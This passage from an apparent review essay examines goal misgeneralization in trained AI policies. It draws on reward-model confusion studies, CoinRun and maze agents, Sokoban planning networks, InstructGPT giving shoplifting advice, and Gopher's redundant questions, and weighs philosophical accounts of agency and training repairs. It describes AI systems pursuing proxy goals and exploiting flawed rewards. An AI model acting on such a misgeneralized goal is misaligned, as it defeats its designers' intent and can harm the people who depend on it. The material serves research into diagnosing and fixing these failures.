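Even then, the answer depends on what the variables mean. If the programmer had named the swapped variable "day", its readings would be correct and the weight on it would be the mistake. Other uses of the variable can help settle this. If the assistant also uses it to print itineraries and describes a midnight departure as a day flight, the fault is in perception.

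### How a cue can become a goal

Engineers often can't write down the reward they want, so they train a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour from people's choices between pairs of examples. A common method assumes that the probability of someone preferring run *B* to run *A* is:

*P*(*B* preferred to *A*) = exp(*r*(*B*)) / (exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*)))

Here *r* is the total reward the model assigns to a run. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model relies on a spurious feature at this stage, it makes the same kind of error as a classifier that detects wolves by the snow. It ranks some pairs wrongly, but it doesn't act to bring anything about.

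When engineers use the reward model to train a policy, reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour raises the score, so it can push the spurious feature far beyond its range in the original comparisons.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons. They then trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true one.

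| Measure | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward given to the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward given to the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

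The last two rows show that the fault was in the reward model. In every task, it gave a higher score to the policy that did the task badly, so reinforcement learning had succeeded at raising the score. If the reward model had scored the good policy higher, the next step would have been to check how the bad one was trained.

In the feeding task, the reward model had learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all training runs kept the spoon in front of the face, where a smaller signed difference also meant a shorter distance. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

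In the reaching task, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward. The reward model correctly scored an arm that reached the target above one that only folded up, but it gave an even higher score to an arm that folded up and spun very fast. Removing the joint angles and speeds from its inputs greatly improved the policy. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position was relevant and the reward model used it wrongly.

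High accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't protect against this. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion, meaning causal confusion while a system learns a reward. It isn't goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition, because the policy received incorrect feedback. The reward model generalised badly from mostly correct preferences, and the policy learned what the reward model rewarded.

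The policy was therefore trained to pursue the spurious feature, but this doesn't show that the feature is its goal. The spinning arm may have learned only a fixed sequence of motor commands. One could test this by restraining one of its joints and seeing whether it finds another way to gain speed.

Shah and colleagues discuss a language model whose failure could come from either stage. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have seen so few harmful questions in that training that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the feedback on such answers was inconsistent, and Shah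 and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. Comparing the reward model's scores for the shoplifting advice and a refusal would help locate the fault. If the refusal scored higher, the policy had generalised badly from a reward that was right about this case.

### Policies without labelled parts

Most trained policies have no separate reward function to read, but if a policy is small enough, one can read all of it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* presents a policy for a grid with lava as a short decision tree, which shows that the policy had not captured the task. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. But when the goal or the lava was moved, the agent got stuck, which looks more like a lost ability. Reading the tree showed that the policy would fail in new layouts, but it didn't reveal a wrong goal.

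Large networks sometimes have a part that looks like a reward function, such as the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which parts of the image most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

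The critic therefore detects a cue for reward, the end wall. In training, reaching the wall meant a reward was about to arrive, and the critic learned to predict the reward from the wall. A high estimate at a wall with no coin is a false prediction, so it resembles a wrong belief more than a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues changed the images but not the critic's internal activity, so they didn't test what editing that activity would do.

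Also, the actor chooses the actions, and the critic only helps train it. The test with the permeable wall showed that the two had learned different things.

### Editing a maze network

Mini and colleagues looked for goals in the part of the network that chooses actions. The activity about halfway through their maze network forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. High values in 11 of these channels marked the position of the cheese.

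To test whether these channels affected the mouse's movements, researchers replaced the channels' values with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the replacement changed the move in only 11%. The channels therefore affect movement mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information.

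When Mini and colleagues set a single value out of 32,768, in one channel, very high, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the farther the chosen place was from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

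The channels detect a cue, but they also seem to represent an outcome. The rest of the network can often find a route to whatever place they mark. A rule like "step toward the cheese" couldn't do this in a maze where the route first leads away from the cheese. However, the edits don't show whether the channels encode the mouse's goal or its perception of the cheese. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the network's activity changed when cheese was present, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often acted as though the cheese wasn't there. In terms of the three-part planner, this edit could have changed perception and left the goal intact.

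Cheese was also the *intended* goal, so explaining the failure requires finding what sends the mouse to the corner. Mini and colleagues made a similar vector by comparing a maze with a version whose top right corner was higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely. If the vector had captured a goal of reaching the corner, subtracting it should have weakened that goal. The mouse may instead generally tend to move up and right through the maze when the cheese doesn't attract it strongly enough.

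The search could also have missed an existing corner goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a single system may have several mechanisms that direct it toward the same goal, and that its internal activity need not contain the whole goal. Although a successful edit can show that a representation affects behaviour, a failed edit is weak evidence that the system has no corner goal.

### Plans in a network trained without a planner

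Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game. The network has memory and does three rounds of computation before each move.

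Probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. For each square of the game board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board.

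The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate. The network seemed to search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

They then edited the plans in levels designed to have a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or a box toward the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, using the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

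| Edit to the network's last layer | Success | Success with random probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the agent the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Editing the network's activity is much like blocking a route in the maze, except that the barrier is inside the network. The agent changed its route and still got the boxes onto the targets, so the edited activity represents a way of reaching that outcome.

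Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network plans. Certain channels, which they call path channels, store the direction in which a box or the agent will leave each square. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and targets, and its weights extend each piece one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

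When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of all 59 path channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the 37 non-path channels reduced it by only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which allowed the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

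This network contains both cue detectors and a represented outcome. Some channels detect targets, and the planning process treats those positions as where boxes should end up. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence for a search is strong, and it shows that a policy can learn to plan without a built-in planner.

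Taufeeque and colleagues also found a shortcut within the search. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network instead relies on which route's pieces meet first, and that is usually the shorter route. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The cue is hard to assign to any one part of the three-part planner because it affects how the search compares plans. The agent still pushes boxes to targets, so calling this a wrong goal would exaggerate the fault.

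Neither Sokoban study separated the targets from something that always accompanied them in training. An experimenter could do this by training a network with every target on a red square, then moving the red squares elsewhere. If the backward paths started from the red squares, the network would be planning toward the wrong place. The experimenter would still have to check whether it was mistaking red squares for targets.

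### When a probe relies on a cue

A probe can rely on a spurious correlation, just like the policy it is meant to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. They compared probes with path channels by using each to force a different move. For the agent's own movements, edits based on probes worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the path channels. The gap was much smaller for box movements, at 82.5% and 86.3% respectively.

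Arghal and colleagues found a similar gap in the language model that moved through text grids. Many of the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the map that their probe reconstructed, but the share fell from 88% in grids with few walls to 37% in mazes. Errors in the model's representation of the grid therefore explain a smaller share of its mistakes in mazes. In preliminary tests, they also replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions that the probes read, had no effect on the model's moves. Replacing it in all layers changed the moves, but only when the replacement was made at certain other positions. The map may therefore reflect how the model represents the grid without being the information it uses to choose a move.

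AI agents can now do part of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents without internet access a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network formed plans. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings that Du and Chung listed from Bush and colleagues' paper. They may have encountered the paper in training, but other research systems using the same models recovered less than 20%, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The agents were better at finding information with probes than at testing its effects with interventions, and they didn't discover that the network searches from both ends.

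## Whether the distinction lies in the policy or in its description

The diagnostic tests assume that a policy either follows a cue or pursues an outcome, but one could object that every policy does both and the observer chooses which to mention. For example, Shah and colleagues give the goal "detect snow" to the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They give the goal "detect rulers" to a classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and "detect hospital" to a pneumonia classifier whose answers depended partly on which hospital had taken the chest X-ray.

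Any policy can be described either as pursuing a goal or as a set of responses to situations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one can always define a reward for doing exactly what the policy does. One can also list a planner's action in every situation without mentioning an outcome. The two descriptions agree everywhere, even in situations nobody will ever test, so more behavioural data can't be evidence for one over the other.

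In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition, on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on choices the observer makes, which they call a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

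The diagnostic tests are still useful even if this argument is right. A robot that drives around a wall to the lamp behaves differently from one that pushes against the wall, whatever anyone calls them. Someone who says the second robot has "the goal of stepping toward the lamp" still has to predict that it will push. The argument only raises doubt about whether "cue" and "goal" name two kinds of policy or two ways of describing the same one.

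### A model that asks "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues' experiment with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, is a harder case than the classifiers. The prompt described a computer that asks for the values of unknown variables and gives the answer once it has them all. Ten worked examples followed, each with two unknowns. The model then had to evaluate a new expression with zero to three unknowns.

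The model generalised correctly to expressions with one and three unknowns. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user said "6". For 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8. Shah and colleagues say its goal was to query the user at least once before answering.

The results rule out the simplest cue rule, which is to copy the two-question pattern of the examples, because the model asked one question when there was one unknown. But they all fit a slightly longer rule, which is to open with a question, ask for any letter that still has no value, then answer. They also fit a wrong belief that the user wanted the computer to ask a question first, as it did in all ten examples. Arguably, nothing went wrong, because Gopher was trained to predict text, and after ten examples that open with a question, another opening question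 is a reasonable prediction.

If adding a line to the prompt saying that the computer should never ask about numbers stops the redundant questions, then by Shah and colleagues' tuning test, the model had the ability to do the task. But the line might have corrected a belief about the task or replaced one goal with another. A robot learns where the charger is by seeing it, which is clearly different from being given a new goal. A prompted language model gets its information and its instructions through the same text, so this test can't separate the two.

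### Which description predicts better

One reply is that descriptions can be better or worse even if the observer chooses them. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett proposed treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. This works well for people and chess programs. Dennett pointed out that it also predicts the behavior of a lectern, if we say the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but we learn nothing new about the lectern this way.

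In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that this doesn't make goals a convenient fiction. He counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data bit by bit, even if that description contains a few errors.

In the lamp room, which has 25 squares, the robot and the lamp can occupy different squares in 600 ways, so a complete list of the robot's responses has 600 entries. If a wall also occupies one of the remaining 23 squares, the list grows to 13,800. For a robot that goes around walls, the goal description "take a shortest open route to the lamp" is accurate and still fits on one line. "Step toward the lamp" also fits on one line, but it makes wrong predictions about that robot.

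For the snow classifier, "responds to snow" and "has the goal of detecting snow" are about equally short and lead to the same predictions, so the second description has no advantage over the first. Shah and colleagues say the intentional stance inspired their definition, but they leave out whether calling the behaviour goal-directed helps predict it.

Abel and colleagues would answer that usefulness is just another choice of frame, and they mention Dennett's test as one common way to choose. They seem right, but the choice isn't arbitrary for someone who has to decide whether to let a robot into an unfamiliar building. They show that an observer needs some frame, but not that all frames predict equally well, and they suggest comparing frames by predictive power as future work.

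This view cannot decide between descriptions that tie. "Ask at least once" and "open with a question" are about equally short and predict the same replies from Gopher. The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices can score the descriptions in such cases, but it can't break a real tie. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that no further fact would settle who was right. The maze mouse that sometimes ignores cheese may be an example, since "it has two goals" and "it wants cheese but sees badly" could each predict its behaviour better in some mazes.

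### What the policy brings about under interventions

Another reply is to define a goal as an outcome that the policy brings about under many interventions, meaning deliberate changes to its environment. The snow classifier then has no goal of producing snow, since its labels don't affect the weather. The definition has to compare the policy's actions with others it could have taken, because some outcomes would occur whatever the policy did. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing a mouse's cheese with a black hole, where the mouse would end up under almost any intervention, whichever way it moved.

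Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that doing well under enough interventions requires knowledge of causes. A made-up example shows the idea behind their proof. A robot has to say whether a charger is on the left or the right, and earns a point if it is correct. The charger starts on the left with probability *p*, which an observer doesn't know. The observer tells the robot that with probability *q* nobody will touch the charger, and that otherwise someone will move it to the right.

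The charger is now on the left with probability *qp*, so the robot should say "left" only if *qp* is above 1/2. If it switches its answer at *q* = 0.625, we can infer from its choices that *p*, a fact about the room, is 1/(2 × 0.625), or 0.8. Repeating the experiment while someone holds the lamp on one side would show whether the lamp affects where the charger is.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, an observer who knows the best choice under every mixture of such changes can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model, in which weak causal links may be missing. An agent that has learned only that lamps and chargers go together, and not what causes what, must therefore do badly under at least one of these changes.

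Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can follow many different instructions. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. One is to try a certain action *n* times and get a certain result at most *r* times, and the other is to get it more than *r* times. A capable agent picks the likelier goal. By raising *r* until the choice flips, the observer can estimate the probability *P* that the action leads to that result. If the agent can handle sequences of *n* subgoals and achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most:

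√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 with 11 subgoals and 0.07 with 101. A simplified version of the method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

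The two theorems rest on different assumptions:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The observer already knows the reward function | The agent receives each goal as an instruction |
| Environment | The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment | A finite set of states that the agent can see in full, with fixed rules and every state reachable from every other |
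| Required competence | Near-optimal choices under all mixtures of local changes to any variable, when told which change has occurred | A bounded failure rate on sequences of subgoals |
| What the observer recovers | The causal graph and probabilities of whatever affects the reward | The probability that each action leads from one state to another |

*Local* here means that the change to a variable depends only on that variable's own value, as when someone shifts an object by a fixed distance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the later theorem to randomness, to less general agents and to agents that can't see everything.

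Both theorems take the goal as given, so we can't use them to determine whether the CoinRun agent was after the coin or the end of the level. They also don't show that the agent consults a model when it acts. A gigantic table listing the best action for every case would satisfy the assumptions, and an observer could extract the same model from it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the policy uses it to plan. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model.

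But one of Richens and Everitt's assumptions helps against the redescription argument. They exclude any goal whose best decision rule is the same however the environment behaves, and the redescribed goals are of this kind. "Say *wolf* if the picture contains this white texture" requires the same answers whether wolves live in snow or in deserts. "Ask at least one question" requires no knowledge of arithmetic. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is different, because the right setting depends on whether the heater heats.

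Even "detect snow" can pass this test if "snow" means snow in the scene rather than a texture in the picture. Where white sand is common, the best guess about a white patch changes. A frozen classifier's output for the same patch won't change when the photographs start coming from a desert, so "responds to this texture" describes it better.

This reply doesn't specify how many interventions a policy has to withstand before it counts as having a goal. The robot policy π0.5, for example, reliably reached an object that had moved a short way but usually missed one that had moved far. One could say that it has the goal of reaching the object within a certain range, or that only its final approach is flexible.

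### Whether it would act differently if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a system counts as an agent only if changing the effects of its actions would change the policy it chooses.

In their smallest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the mouse slipped three-quarters of the time instead, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice would then go left, while a mouse with a habit of going right would still go right.

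The method can also separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means to something else. Suppose someone arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it stands. If it stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

This test avoids a weakness of comparing descriptions by length. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, every description of its behaviour is short, but the choice may still depend on its consequences. The test also excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

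Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The frozen policy generally isn't an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

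On this test, the frozen CoinRun agent has no goal. The training process does have one, which seems to be the coin, since training would have produced a different policy if the designers had put the reward somewhere else. Neither has the goal of reaching the end of the level. The standard examples of goal misgeneralization would then be cases where a process with the right goal produced a tool that works only in one kind of level. Retraining the agent to see whether it adapts wouldn't show whether the agent has a goal, because that would test the training process again.

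A policy with memory can be an exception, because it can change its behaviour during a run even if its parameters are frozen. For example, a language model may press a different button once a user explains that two buttons have swapped functions. Whether such a system passes the test depends on what information it gets about the change. Failing doesn't prove much either, since most of Hershberger's chicks failed a similar test although they were hungry for the food.

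The wall test is harder to classify. A wall changes what moving right does, and a robot that drives around it has responded to the change. But the robot can see the wall, so the wall could also count as one more input to an unchanged policy. Abel and colleagues use this ambiguity to argue that adaptation depends on the observer's frame, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables are chosen. Two people who agree about everything the robot does can therefore classify the test differently.

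### Where belief ends and goal begins

One might instead look for the goal inside the policy. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then both defines agency and serves as evidence for it. On a structural view, a policy has a goal if part of it represents an outcome and the rest selects actions that lead to that outcome.

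On the structural view, the snow classifier has no goal because, as far as anyone has shown, it doesn't compare the consequences of saying "wolf" with those of saying "husky". The Sokoban networks that extend paths from boxes to targets do have a goal. The view gives no clear verdict on π0.5, because π0.5 has competing routes from instruction to movement. Gopher's questions also remain unexplained, because Shah and colleagues measured only the probabilities of its replies.

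Langosco and colleagues think goals are easier to separate from abilities in reinforcement learning, where the problem includes a reward, than in supervised learning. They illustrate the difficulty in supervised learning with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Researchers disagree about whether the classifier is malfunctioning or is correctly using patterns that people don't notice.

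The designers drew the line between the reward and the environment when they wrote down the problem. A network trained on that problem doesn't have to store its knowledge and its preferences in different places, or have anything that corresponds neatly to either.

Some theories of action don't separate goals from beliefs. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent predicts what it will observe and acts to make its predictions come true. A hungry animal, for example, "expects" to be fed. Active inference treats what other theories call a reward as one of the agent's prior beliefs, so a wrong goal is a kind of wrong belief.

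Ordinary decision theory has a similar problem. Suppose two robots have to choose between going left and going right to find a single charger. Robot A believes that the charger is on the left with probability 0.8 and values charging equally on either side. Robot B thinks both sides are equally likely but values charging on the left four times as much. Each multiplies probability by value:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
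| --- | --- | --- |
| Going left | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Going right | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Both robots favour the left by four to one. If a sensor gives a signal that is six times as likely when the charger is on the right, the figures for going right rise to 1.2 and 3 before rescaling, and both robots switch sides. They would also react in the same way to any other evidence about where the charger is. No experiment with a single charger can show which robot has the unusual belief and which has the unusual preference.

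An experiment with two chargers can distinguish Robot A from Robot B. If both chargers are in plain view, one on each side, Robot A has no reason to prefer either, while Robot B goes left. Someone could still insist that Robot B has Robot A's beliefs, plus a preference for the left that applies only when there are two chargers. But that adds a condition just to save the description, and Dennett's view gives a reason to reject it.

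Active inference uses one word for both beliefs and goals, but a modeller can still distinguish them in practice with the same kind of test, by asking which of an agent's expectations change when the evidence contradicts them. A robot that expects to find a charger under the lamp should give up that expectation when it sees a bare floor. If it instead "expects" to *be* under the lamp, it will drive there to make the expectation true.

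Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that inspecting a network's internals can make the distinction objective. Researchers who train a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks must start with examples they already consider goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be true, but the fit still depends partly on the system.

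### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will snap at a fly, but also at a moving lead pellet. It may be aiming at flies and mistaking the pellet for one, or it may be aiming at any small, dark, moving object, in which case it has made no mistake.

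Natural selection plays the part of training here. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was an insect, so a frog that snapped at such things did just as well as one that snapped at flies. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection therefore can't settle which of the two the frog is targeting. His own answer was that the target is small, dark, moving things, since the frog snaps at flies only because they fit that description and would keep snapping at other things that fit it if flies looked different.

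Karen Neander reached a similar answer by a different argument. Biologists explain how the frog's visual system works by saying that it detects small, dark, moving things, and that system is working normally when the frog snaps at a pellet. On her account, an error requires a malfunction, as when a toad with brain damage lunges at objects it would normally avoid. In the terms used for policies, the frog follows a cue rule that has stopped being useful. Neither answer immediately explains why the target is a dark object and not a dark patch on the retina. The same question arises for a maze network, which might be responding to cheese or to a few cheese-coloured pixels.

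Ruth Millikan looked at the parts of the frog that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it put food in their stomachs, so for Millikan the signal means food, and the frog mistakes the pellet for food. The frog then has the right goal and a wrong belief. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent always aims at the coin, because running right earned a reward only when it led to the coin. No policy trained on a correct reward could then have a wrong goal, even if it skilfully went to the wrong place. Millikan's view also leaves open whether the frog is after flies, food or nutrients, since its ancestors got all three at once.

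Fred Dretske's answer is the most useful for someone testing a policy. His example was a bacterium that follows the Earth's magnetic field down to water with little oxygen, and that a magnet can lure to its death. Because the bacterium relies on only one cue, Dretske saw no good reason to say that its sensor was for finding low oxygen rather than magnetic north. The case is different for an animal that can learn new signs of the same thing, with no fixed limit on what those signs might be. Its cues vary over its lifetime, and only the thing they indicate stays the same.

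A similar experiment could be run on a policy with memory. An experimenter could disguise the coin, let a sound indicate where it is for part of a run, and see whether the policy starts to follow the sound. If it did, and then switched to a light when the sound stopped being reliable, "it goes to the coin" would explain more than any list of cues. A frozen policy without memory can't learn a new cue during a run, so Dretske's condition gives no answer for most of the game agents described above.

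## Choosing a repair

Someone who has to fix a policy needs a diagnosis only if different causes call for different repairs. Ngo and colleagues' warning about policies that plan is one reason to think they do. A better model of consequences should reduce capability failures, but can also make a policy with a wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. A robot reaches whatever it is heading for in 40% of runs, and better predictions of how its wheels grip the floor would raise this to 90%. The penalty is 10 for reaching the lamp, because the lamp now hangs over a stairwell, 1 for reaching neither the lamp nor the charger, and zero for reaching the charger.

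| What the robot does | Average cost before | Average cost after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans a route to the charger | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Plans a route to the lamp | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Steps toward the lamp by a fixed rule | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The argument doesn't apply directly to a cue rule, which makes no predictions and so can't benefit from better ones. Other improvements can still make a cue rule more harmful. With better cameras, for example, the robot will spot more lamps and follow them from farther away. If the robot instead wants to charge and wrongly believes that lamps charge batteries, a better model of consequences could correct that belief, even though the same upgrade makes a wrong goal more harmful.

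A policy with a wrong goal is harder to contain, because it can find a way around a barrier that would stop a cue rule. But the harm a failure does depends first on the task, so a cue rule can do more harm than a wrong goal. The cloned driver that waits for its own brake light would hit a pedestrian, while the mouse that runs to the corner of the maze only misses its cheese. The diagnosis is more useful for predicting whether the harm will grow as the policy improves and whether a simple safeguard will hold.

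### Breaking the correlation in the data

The obvious repair is to add training situations where the cue no longer predicts the right action. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. This repair works whether the policy learned a cue rule or a wrong goal, since following either one now earns less reward.

More demonstrations with the same correlation don't help. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside it. In a simplified version, let *c* and *b* be the positions of the cup and the bowl, each measured from its own average, so that *c* = *b* in every demonstration. The robot reaches to *w*<sub>1</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b*. The person's weights are (1, 0), but any pair that adds up to 1, such as (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), fits just as well. All these pairs would still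 fit after a thousand more demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place. If someone then moves the bowl 20 cm, a robot with weights (0, 1) misses the cup by 20 cm. Without noise, one demonstration with the bowl somewhere else would have ruled out every pair except the right one.

Their own remedy is to have a teacher point out the relevant objects by sticking small markers on some and naming others aloud. The system hides the rest of the image while it learns. A second stage of training teaches the robot to work without the markers and spoken hints. People took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers for a coffee-making task. But the teacher has to know which objects matter, just as someone adding varied data has to know which correlation to break.

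### Letting an adversary find the telling situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method that doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy goal in advance. It uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible reward in a level:

*G*(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the mix:

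min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>Λ</sub> E<sub>θ∼Λ</sub>[*G*(π; θ)]

Here Λ is the adversary's mix of levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and a mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0 in those mazes and 1 in all others. Its average reward is 0.99, so ordinary training may not correct this behavior. An adversary would give the mouse only mazes from that 1%, where its regret is 1.

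Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem covers when ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy and how badly that policy can do later. If the policy can lose more than *C* in reward on each of a fraction β of the levels it meets after training, its average reward may fall more than β*C* short of the best possible. With β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.8, the shortfall can exceed 0.72.

They prove in their second theorem that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on whatever mix the adversary chooses. The theorem concerns only how much intended reward the policy earns, so it rules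 out losing more than ε of that reward to either a cue rule or a proxy goal. Developers can therefore use this repair without first diagnosing which one the policy learned.

Regret-based training assumes that the designers can train in levels where the correlation breaks and that the reward is correct there. If the reward function also rewards reaching the empty corner, searching for regret won't reveal a problem. When the policy can't observe the whole level, a weaker version of the bound holds.

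In practice, training only approximates the adversary. One method stores levels, estimates the policy's regret on each, and replays those with the highest regret. A more flexible method also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both in their three gridworlds, varying the share of telling levels from 10% down to 1 in 100,000. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed about 10% telling levels to succeed, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1% and some with less. The editing method succeeded in all three gridworlds at every share above zero, provided it could calculate the regret exactly.

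Regret usually can't be calculated exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible score. In practice, it is estimated as the highest score the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its recent score. This estimate was misleading in keys and chests. The most informative levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely reached a high score by chance. If it has never opened more than one chest in a level and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although two chests remain shut. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

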